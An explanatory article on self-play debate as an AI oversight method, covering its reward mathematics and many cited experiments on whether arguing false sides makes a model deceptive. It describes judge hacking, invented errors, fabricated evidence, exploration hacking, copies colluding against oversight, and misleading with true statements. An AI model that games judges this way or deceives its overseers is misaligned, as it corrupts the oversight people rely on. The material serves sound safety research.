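# Self-play debate and deception: what happens when one model is trained to argue both sides

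## Debate as a way to train AI, and what it means for one model to play both sides

Debate, in AI safety research, is a training method in which two AI models argue over a question before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, and each earns reward for persuading the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Usually one network plays both debaters, under two different instructions. So when the debaters disagree about a question with one right answer, training rewards the same network for winning with the truth and for winning with a falsehood. The worry is that practice at winning with falsehoods has a lasting effect on the model. An informal conjecture known as the Waluigi effect holds that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out,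 and dishonesty seems especially easy to bring out in a model that has rehearsed lying.

### Why a weaker judge needs help

Much of the training that turns a language model into an assistant depends on someone scoring its answers. This works as long as the scorer can tell good answers from bad ones. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that people who don't understand the science can't give a model useful feedback on a long report about public policy or scientific experiments.

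In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell because the model had found easier ways to please the judge than solving the problem. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. When the researchers added an opponent that attacked each solution, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (about 75% against 73%) and stayed near it. The hope behind debate is that an opponent who points out the one bad step in an argument leaves the judge much less to check.

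### One debate, from question to reward

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives a short example in which two models debate why a family in a short story is travelling together. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

Debater A has to defend the answer that the family are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and Debater B has to defend the answer that they hope to make money. They write their opening speeches without seeing each other's. A quotes a character called Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community. B quotes Grampa on the hundred million dollars he made. In the second round, each disputes the other's evidence. A calls Grampa's line a personal grievance, and B replies that Reba is talking about having children, not about colonies. The judge,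 a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts, reads all four speeches, picks a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

That confidence becomes the reward, which is calculated without the answer key. If the judge puts 70% on the missionaries, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3.

### Who picks the answers

The family debate is an assigned-side debate, meaning the designers tell each debater which answer to defend. One answer is correct and the other is plausible but wrong, so one debater always defends the wrong answer.

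Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a proposer-critic debate instead. One debater, Alice, solves a problem in its own way, and the other, Bob, reads the solution and comments on it. In one transcript, the task is to find the smallest possible product of two related expressions that add up to 8. Alice derives a lower bound of about 3.62 for one expression and computes the product at that value. Bob correctly objects that no positive numbers reach that bound, and the judge rules against Alice. The judge votes eight times on every solution. Alice's reward is the share of votes in its favour and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes for Alice give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. When Alice's solution is correct, Bob can gain only by making the judge doubt it, even though nobody assigns Bob a false claim to defend.

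Designers can also let the debaters choose their sides. Under the 2018 rules, each agent states its own answer, and both may give the same one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a halfway version called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly and its opponent defends the other. The model's own answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. This setup therefore lets one debater argue honestly on most questions, but its opponent has to defend a false answer on those same questions.

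Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions, but no opponent responds. In the standard version, experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of an AI model has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. So a model that learns to argue against an opponent who can correct it will mostly use those skills without one.

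### How reward changes a network that plays two parts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that responses that scored well become more probable. In a simple version, the training program samples several responses to one prompt, scores them, and for each response moves the weights in proportion to

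(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here π is the probability the network gives the response, the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest, r is the reward, and r̄ is the average reward of the group. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of the same solution and they earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.5. The update makes the critique that earned 0.75 more likely and the one that earned 0.25 less likely. The other two earned the average, so they contribute nothing to the update. Whether a critique is true affects the update only through its effect on the judge.

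Arnesen and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a method closely related to reinforcement learning. The model writes two speeches from the same position in a debate, and the judge's confidence determines how strongly the model should prefer one of them. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is σ(7 × (0.8 − 0.6)) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 7 is a scaling constant the researchers chose. Training then adjusts the weights towards an 80–20 preference for the better speech, measured relative to the model's starting point. Both speeches defend the same answer, so the method teaches the model to argue a given side better but never directly teaches it which side to take, which affects the kind of deceptiveness one should expect.

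In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves as the model does. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use one set of weights for both roles, Alice and Bob. The model plays Alice in roughly half of each training batch and Bob in the other half, and both halves update the same weights. An update that makes a bluff more likely after Bob's prompt can therefore also slightly change what the model does after any other prompt. The researchers list this interference between the two roles as a drawback of sharing weights, and note that separate weights would double the memory needed.

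The two debaters differ only in their prompts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran debates without training the debaters. They describe the two prompts as nearly identical. Each explains the game, gives the transcript so far and names the answer to defend. The line that names the answer is the side prompt. A network computes its probabilities from all the text it is given, so changing that one line is enough to tilt every sentence of the speech toward a different answer, even though the weights are the same.

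### Personas

Whether a habit learned under Bob's prompt shows up elsewhere may depend on what the network learned it as. Researchers often discuss this in terms of personas.

Before any training with rewards, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In much of that text, real or invented people are speaking, and the model must keep track of who they are to predict it well. In a story from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which requires it to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. A persona is a character with stable traits that a model can speak as. According to Marks and colleagues, later training selects and refines one persona, the helpful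 Assistant, more than it rebuilds the model's set of characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of several models that separates the Assistant from other characters. Researchers can measure activity along this direction when a model seems to drift out of role.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds the condition that one persona may behave differently in different situations, but its values have to stay the same. A debater could therefore be one character, like a barrister who argues whichever side they are given, or two, an honest speaker on the true side and a liar on the false one. Marks and colleagues would expect the difference to matter, because they think training on a response makes the Assistant more like whatever character would have given that response in that situation. For example, someone who writes insecure code on request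 is following instructions, but someone who slips it to a client who wanted working code is probably malicious. A debater is openly told to argue one side, which favours the barrister reading, although a debater that invents evidence has gone further than it was told to.

This picture is probably incomplete. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that after assistant training, models predict the next word with much more certainty when they continue their own text, and with the most certainty when they do so as the default Assistant. The models showed almost none of this effect before that training, so the Assistant seems to be more than one persona among many. The summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after the prediction phase makes models less persona-like. Debate training is this kind of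 training, so persona-based predictions may become less reliable the more of it a model receives.

### Three things that "deceptive" can mean

Calling a model deceptive conflates at least three properties. Deceptive competence is the ability to make a false claim convincing. Deceptive disposition is the tendency to deceive without being asked to. Elicitation difficulty is the amount of prompting or further training needed to make the model deceive.

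Suppose a model told to defend the wrong answer about the travelling family wins four debates in ten (all figures here are invented). That is a lot for the losing side, so its competence is high. When a reader simply asks why the family is travelling, the model gives the answer it finds best supported. It knowingly misleads the reader in only one of ten thousand such exchanges, so its disposition is low. Neither figure gives its elicitation cost, which might be three hundred examples of further training to make it lie to readers. After debate training, the model wins six debates in ten and still misleads one reader in ten thousand, but twenty examples are now enough to make it lie to readers. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary conversations would report no change.

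Competence is the easiest of the three to measure, though scores can be hard to interpret. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well models persuade people of true and false claims. It found no difference when people had little confidence in their own answer, but false claims did relatively worse with people who were already sure of the truth. A low score can also reflect reluctance to argue for a false claim. Kenton and colleagues (2024) warn that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have hampered whichever one argued the false side.

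An experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) shows that a model can be easy to prompt into deception without being good at it, although the researchers do not describe the result in these terms. They told Alice to give a wrong final answer. One instruction was enough to elicit the deception, but Alice made inexplicable leaps and sometimes failed to hide the plan. As training went on, this particular deceit became harder to elicit. Alice stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. Bob, however, was told to mislead a weakened judge and kept inventing errors late into training, and the judge believed them. The experiment tested both roles only inside debates, with the instruction present throughout, so it leaves open how training in either role would affect an ordinary conversation.

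That gap matters because of how designers plan to use these models. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton liken Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that Bob may lie, since they keep only Alice's first answer once training is over. But dropping Bob's speeches doesn't undo what Bob's rewards did to the weights, because Alice runs on the same ones. When an audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulation, Michael answered that the other debater has to point the manipulation out. If that works, it protects the judge during the debate and may also make lying less rewarding, but it doesn't settle what the model is like afterwards.

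Training that rewards a model for winning from either side should make it somewhat more competent. It is an open question whether rewarding the same model for winning on the false side also makes it more inclined to deceive when nobody has asked it to, or easier to turn into a deceiver, or whether only its competence changes.

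## Why designers let one model debate itself

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, and the easiest way to get them was to have one network play both sides. They explain why in one sentence of their 2018 paper, which says that a debater that is too strong might lie in ways its opponent can't refute. Giving both debaters the same weights seems to remove that danger.

### The case for an equal opponent

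Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy. Irving and colleagues compared it to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself, is any good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the best reply to that, and so on until the game ends, and then count the points. They hoped arguments would work the same way, and they based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, lying makes it easy for an equally skilled opponent to win, and both debaters should end up telling the truth. They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

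It matters that the two debaters are equally skilled. Suppose one defends a wrong answer with a twenty-line calculation and hides the mistake in line 13. The judge has time to check only one line, which the opponent chooses. An opponent skilled enough to have planted the mistake can usually spot it, pick line 13 and win. A weaker opponent that can't follow the calculation has to guess, so it wins only one debate in twenty despite defending the right answer.

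Chess ratings suggest a rough way to write this down:

P(honest side wins) = σ(a + s_honest − s_liar)

The two s terms are the debaters' skills, a is the advantage that comes from defending the truth, and σ is the same squashing function as before. If a is 1, the honest side wins 73% of debates when the skills are equal, but only 27% when the liar is 2 points stronger. Self-play is meant to cancel the two skill terms but doesn't change a, so the method depends on a being positive.

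### Equal players, unequal sides

The one experiment in the 2018 paper comes close to measuring a. Two debaters see a handwritten digit, and each names the digit it will argue for, one right and one wrong. They then take turns revealing six pixels to the judge, an image classifier that sees nothing else. Both debaters choose pixels with the same search procedure and search budget, so they are equally skilled. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and got credit if any of them worked. Without a debate, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels.

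The truth had a clear advantage on average, but on some images the lie was easier to defend. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater wasn't allowed to show one. The rule that the liar had to commit to a digit in advance mattered even more. Without it, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%, even though the debaters were exactly as well matched as before.

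*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models persuade better when they defend positions they already hold, and that the second speaker has a significant advantage. On factual questions, the effect of belief should help the truth when the model knows the answer and hurt it when the model is mistaken. In the same experiments, however, arguments that went against a model's beliefs received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win. If a judge already leans towards a falsehood, the debater defending it has an advantage on that question, even when the debaters are evenly matched.

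### What a copy doesn't know

A copy also adds no new knowledge to the debate. If the original model has a fact wrong, so does the copy, and the debate will not expose the error.

Most of the evidence on this comes from a different kind of debate, in which several copies of a model discuss a question and try to agree. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) put teams of ten identical small models through three rounds of discussion on hard mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the final vote discarded correct answers that some team member had already produced, a loss of up to 32.3 percentage points. Letting each copy revise its work alone gave better results for the computation used. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had copies judge whether texts were supported by their sources. The second round of discussion added little that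 was new, and copies with different personas still tended to make the same mistakes.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) attributes one explanation to Choi and colleagues, who treat this kind of discussion as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. If six copies in ten start with the right answer, on average six in ten will have it after another round. Individual copies change their answers, but the share that are right doesn't rise on average, and a majority vote at the start would have done as well.

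These results are evidence that copies of a model give each other little new information, but they are much weaker evidence against debate training, whose purpose is to inform the judge. A model may well miss a mistake while writing a solution and then find it when told to attack that solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained debaters on code and logic problems and found that debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This was true of three of the five model pairings. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. So the opponent's strength relative to the judge may matter more in practice than its strength relative to the other debater.

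It is less clear how much self-play adds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites a study that approximated training by generating several speeches and keeping the best. A critic improved accuracy there, but optimizing the critic through self-play added little. The paper's own experiment used reinforcement learning, and the main benefit of debate appeared only as training went on. This result seems the better guide, since the researchers were trying to prevent a model from learning to fool its judge, which also takes training. The experiment's two debaters shared weights, which suggests that a copy can be a useful opponent despite having the same blind spots, although it can catch only errors that the model can recognize when it looks for them.

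Copies of a model share the same knowledge but can still disagree about who is winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models debate policy motions against identical copies and privately rate their own chances of winning after each speech. Average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, and in 35% of the debates both copies finished above 75%. When the prompt stated that the odds were exactly even, confidence started at 50% and still rose to 57.1%. Policy motions have no answer key, so these results are evidence of overconfidence, not lying. Overconfidence is still a problem for the 2018 design, in which a debate is supposed to end when one side sees that it can't change the judge's mind and resigns. In these models, which weren't trained for debate, being assigned a side seems to have made both copies more confident than the arguments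 justified. Training with rewards for winning might reduce that overconfidence or increase it.

### How much computing power honesty takes

The original theory of debate assumed debaters far stronger than any real model. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them fall in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob names that half and Alice splits it again. After about thirty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The same method covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But Bob must know the true counts to name the false half, and the general theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited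 computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which studies how little a judge needs to look at, makes the same assumption.

With realistic debaters, equal strength does not guarantee that the honest one wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty, which Beth Barnes identified in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Imagine that the twenty-line calculation were a thousand lines long, and that the liar had generated it without knowing which line is false. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake, so the honest one has to guess, even if it is a perfect copy of the liar. The earlier example worked only because the liar knew where the mistake was.

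Theorists have found several ways round this, and they differ in how strong the honest debater has to be.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and the human checks only that step. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on caffeine and learning. The first debater leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, raters look at that one study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Under these rules, an honest debater with a realistic amount of computing power can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power, provided that a patient human could have checked the full argument from beginning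 to end. Because the honest debater no longer needs to match its opponent, there is much less reason here to require equal debaters. The paper still proposes training by self-play, and it also uses copies of a model to catch lies. The judge can put a question to the same model again with the earlier messages deleted, and a liar has trouble giving consistent answers across copies that can't communicate.

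Prover-estimator debate avoids the need to write everything out. Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob assigns each a probability. Alice must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice has buried a flaw without knowing where it is, Bob can give all the smaller claims low probabilities, and Alice has no reliable way to show that any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that an honest Bob wins on average with computing power comparable to Alice's. This theorem is the closest in spirit to the symmetry argument, and its proof constructs Bob by playing Alice against herself. But the two debaters have quite different jobs, and one of the paper's general lessons is that asymmetric roles are valuable. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

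In the most recent of these protocols, Bob's honest strategy can be as simple as drawing a random sample. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and that Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so Alice has miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supportive. Ten random draws from her list will include a miscounted paper about 94% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one miscounted paper would overturn it, and Bob can win by showing that her argument is too fragile. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Both this protocol and prover-estimator debate reject some correct arguments because they are fragile, which seems reasonable when every step rests on human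 judgement.

Even a protocol that always produced the right verdict would leave the debaters some freedom. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can win with true evidence chosen to suggest that the owners neglected the bridge, even though nobody asked about neglect. In their formal version, a debater reports probabilities and nudges each one slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. The nudges are too small for the opponent to challenge, but over many rounds they reveal the fact. In the main theorems, both debaters can draw the same number of samples, so the leak doesn't depend on one being stronger. With the paper's constants, however, the largest nudge sure to go unchallenged is about 0.0004, and revealing one yes-or-no fact would take on the order of a million rounds. Choosing what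 to emphasize in ordinary prose probably leaves far more room. The paper's partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a persistent drift across many rounds, which makes a large enough steady bias a losing strategy but gives the judge more to check. The result matters for deceptive personas because a debater could learn to mislead with true statements and never lose a debate for it.

### What training would have to achieve

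These theorems describe how good debaters would play, but they don't establish that training produces such debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. In the sketch, the agent plays both sides during training. Training has to bring it close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by switching to any other policy; it isn't enough for the reward to level off.

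Buhl and colleagues' main worry here is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Shared weights could make this harder to notice, because both sides may avoid the same argument and the debates will still look balanced. One check they suggest is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that Alice wasn't holding back winning arguments. To run this check, designers have to give Bob separate weights, at least for a while.

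The safety case also depends on the human judgements being mostly right, the protocol defeating obfuscated arguments, and the debaters genuinely opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists that last assumption as a limitation of its own debate experiments. The assumption deserves more scrutiny when the debaters are copies, since two copies with a common hidden aim might find ways to cooperate. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that separate runs of the deployed agent might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same system. They call their overall argument "not strong with current techniques". Even if it succeeded, it would only show honesty in the sense of giving correct answers. A model could meet that standard throughout its work and still be easily made to lie.

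In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question whether competition is always the best way to learn. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters already know how the judge decides. When they have to work this out from the verdicts, two opponents may never learn the right answers in cases where two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In some cases, each wrong verdict also leads to several wrong answers. These are worst-case constructions and may be rare in practice, but they show that debaters can learn poorly even from a well-designed game.

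### Convenience, and what it buys

Designers also have practical reasons to use one model. There is only one set of weights to store and train, and the opponent is always at about the right level. A beginner that faced a fixed expert would lose every debate. All its speeches would earn roughly the same low reward, and since the update depends on differences between rewards, it would learn almost nothing. A debater that outgrew a fixed weak opponent would have the same problem, because its rewards would all be high. When both debaters improve together, the outcome stays uncertain, so the rewards vary enough to learn from. Irving and colleagues listed this natural curriculum as an advantage of the method, and the earlier success of self-play in Go and chess supported their view.

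But debaters can keep pace with each other without improving. They also describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this.

Only one of the proposals depends on the two debaters being the same network. It lets each debater read the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which should make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of the judge. A network can presumably read its own activity more easily than another network's. Designers who only run two prompts on one set of weights, without giving the debaters this access, don't get the benefit.

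The symmetry argument requires only that the debater defending the truth be able to expose any false argument the other side can construct. Two separately trained models of similar ability would meet this requirement, but one model playing both sides might not if it is much better at writing persuasive solutions than at finding the mistakes in them.

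## How much assigned-side training rewards winning falsehoods

In an assigned-side debate, one debater always defends the wrong answer, so half of the speeches that training scores argue for something false. The judge used by Arnesen and colleagues picked the right answer in 77% of debates, and the false side won the other 23%. The higher win rate for the true side doesn't mean that the model mostly learns to be honest, because the debater is assigned its side and can't learn to choose a better one.

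### What the update responds to

Call the debater's prompt x. It contains the question, the transcript so far and the side prompt. Call the speech y. Training tries to raise the average reward that the network earns from this prompt:

V(x) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

The sum runs over every speech the network could write, and r is what a speech earns on average against the current opponent and judge. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

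∇V(x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Subtracting a constant b(x) from every reward that follows this prompt changes the gradient by b(x) · E[∇ log π(y | x)]. This is zero because the probabilities of all possible speeches add up to 1, so any change in the weights that makes some speeches more likely makes others less likely by the same total. *Proof of Policy Gradient Theorem in Simple Cases* (2018) goes through the same steps. The constant can be anything that doesn't depend on the speech, such as a debater's average win rate on its assigned side.

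The 54-point gap between the two sides therefore has no effect on the expected update. When a prompt assigns the wrong answer, training compares the speeches written from that prompt with one another and makes the more convincing ones more likely. It favors a speech that wins 10% of the time over one that wins 5%. The network could admit that the other answer is right, but such a speech would get almost no reward, so training would make admissions rarer.

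Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the training program subtracts each side's own win rate from its rewards. That win rate is the baseline, like r̄ in the earlier update rule, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage.

| | True side | False side |
|---|---|---|
| Share of debates won | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Advantage of a win | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| Advantage of a loss | −0.77 | −0.23 |
| Average size of the advantage | 0.354 | 0.354 |

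False-side wins are rarer, but each one counts for more in training, and the two effects cancel exactly. The average weight is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354 on both sides, so by this measure training puts as much weight on making falsehoods convincing as on making truths convincing. The model may still improve more from arguing one side than the other, because improvement also depends on how much a better speech can change the verdict.

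The two debaters' updates don't cancel, even though their rewards always add up to 1 and both act on the same weights, because they concern different speeches after different prompts. When the false side wins, the update makes its speech more likely after the prompt for the wrong answer and the losing speech less likely after the prompt for the right one. Updates from both sides push a habit that helps from either side, such as quoting the story, in the same direction. A habit that helps only with wrong answers should survive best if the network can tell which kind of answer it must defend.

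### Separate baselines in practice

Sharing a baseline between the two sides makes no difference on average, but it matters in training, which uses limited samples. With a shared baseline of 0.5, the average advantage is +0.27 for true-side speeches and −0.27 for false-side speeches. Each batch therefore tends to make the true-side speeches it contains more likely and the false-side speeches less likely, regardless of quality. These effects average out over many batches, but they add noise. The mean squared advantage is 0.25 with the shared baseline and 0.177 with separate ones.

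Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dealt with the same problem when they trained single models to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, much as defending the truth is in a debate. They keep a running average of results for each role in each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R,  A = R − b

R is the latest result, α sets how slowly the average moves, and A is the advantage. The method is called role-conditioned advantage estimation. Without it, the reasoning that a model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The comparison training used no baseline, so some of the benefit may come from having any baseline rather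 than from having a separate one for each role.

With the group average r̄ as the baseline, training compares each speech for a wrong answer only with other speeches for that answer, so in effect a debater isn't penalized for having a bad case to argue. This makes separate averages for truths and falsehoods unnecessary. The training program couldn't usually keep them in a debate anyway, because it has no label for which side is true.

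### When the false side stops learning

The false side can learn even if it rarely wins, but only if what it writes can change the verdict. In the table, the false side has the same chance of winning every debate. Suppose instead that the judge is always right on 77 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 23. Accuracy is still 77%, but no speech changes any verdict, so neither side learns anything from win-or-lose rewards.

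Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the maximum length of the response, and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The gradient is close to zero when all of a model's responses to a prompt get about the same reward, even if that reward is low. For win-or-lose rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. This is 0.42 when the judge is right 77% of the time and 0.10 when it is right 99% of the time. The standard deviation is the same for p and 1 − p, so a better judge can't weaken the training signal for the false side without weakening it equally for the true side.

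Razin and colleagues also found that a little supervised training on example answers can restore the missing variety. On some datasets, with examples for only 1% of the inputs, later reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them. Debaters often start with this kind of supervised training. Arnesen and colleagues first trained their debater to imitate 2,574 speeches by human and GPT-4 debaters, which gave it ways to argue for wrong answers before reinforcement learning began.

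Graded rewards also train a debater that is losing. When the reward is the judge's confidence, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 trains the model exactly as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, because the target preference is σ(7 × 0.1), or about 0.67, in both cases. A debater can therefore lose every debate about a question and still learn to lose by a smaller margin. Arnesen and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the confidence. With a scaling constant of 1, that would set a target of 0.67 for the first increase and only 0.53 for the second, concentrating training on whichever side is losing. They kept the plain version because it produced the debater that won most often.

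### A harder audience and more fabrication

A recent experiment suggests that a difficult starting position can encourage a model to make things up. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with a larger model as the juror. The setting resembles consultancy because nobody argues for the defence. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and three turns, and is rewarded mainly for increasing the juror's belief that the accused is guilty.

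A neutral juror starts with a belief of 0.5 and a stubborn one with 0.1. The reward formula subtracts this starting belief, but the expected update doesn't change because the belief is a constant. The juror's stubbornness still matters because it changes which speeches work. After 100 training steps against the neutral juror, 73% of games contained at least one fabricated claim about the evidence. Against the stubborn juror, nearly all games did, and the number of such claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

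This is only indirect evidence about the false side of a debate, because the prosecutor always argues for guilt, whether or not the evidence supports it, and has no opponent to point out fabrications. Many of the fabrications may also not have been lies, because training seems to have made the models worse at recognizing unsupported claims as well as more likely to make them. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did, and all versions judged the claims less accurately during a trial than outside one. But the stubborn juror did not reduce fabrication, which suggests that rarely winning isn't enough to stop a model from learning bad habits.

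### An early null result

Researchers have trained debaters with assigned sides in at least two published experiments. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 and two-answer questions about short stories. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's. Its reward was the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the raw score for the other answer. If the judge put 77% on the right answer, the speech for that answer earned about +1.21 and the speech for the wrong answer about −1.21, and both rewards were used to update the same model.

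The debaters became more convincing with training, but judge accuracy was not strongly related to their skill. Radhakrishnan thought this might reflect the limits of models at the time more than a flaw in the method. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps when the judge was also trained, using the answer key, alongside the debaters. This shows that a judge can learn to read debates better, but it doesn't show that debaters become more helpful to a fixed judge.

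A program checked each quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that passed. This makes inventing evidence a poor strategy, but debaters still have many ways to mislead with real evidence. In one transcript, the question is where Dan took a character called Blote. The correct answer is a prison, but the opposing speech argues for a time machine factory. Every quotation in that speech is genuine, including Blote's remark on arrival that this must be the assembly area. Blote was mistaken, but the judge couldn't read the story to find that out. The main quotation supporting the correct answer failed the check.

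In reply to a reader's comment, Radhakrishnan said that in early runs, before the judge was trained, the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by granting that the right answer might look correct at first, then claiming that a closer look favoured its own. Unless the prompts gave the answer away, the model must have been able to tell when it was arguing for the false side. Radhakrishnan gave no figures, but a technique used only with wrong answers is what we would expect from the gradient argument.

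### The first positive result

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a fixed judge more accurate. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the same kind of short-story question.

Their training data came from branching debates. In each one, they designated one debater as the target, which wrote two alternative opening speeches, while its opponent wrote one. On each branch the target then wrote two alternative second speeches, giving the judge four complete debates to score. Suppose the target is defending a wrong answer and the judge's confidence in that answer is 0.35 and 0.25 on one branch and 0.20 and 0.10 on the other (invented figures). Although the target has lost all four debates, its opening speeches average 0.30 and 0.15. σ(7 × 0.15) is about 0.74, so training still pushes the model towards a 74–26 preference for the higher-scoring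 opening. Each pair of second speeches adds another comparison.

That makes three pairs per debate. Each of the 1,252 questions has two debates, one from each side, which gives 7,512 pairs. Half of them, 3,756, compare two speeches for a wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues collected a set of this size twice and trained the final model on both, so it learned from about 7,500 comparisons between speeches defending a wrong answer.

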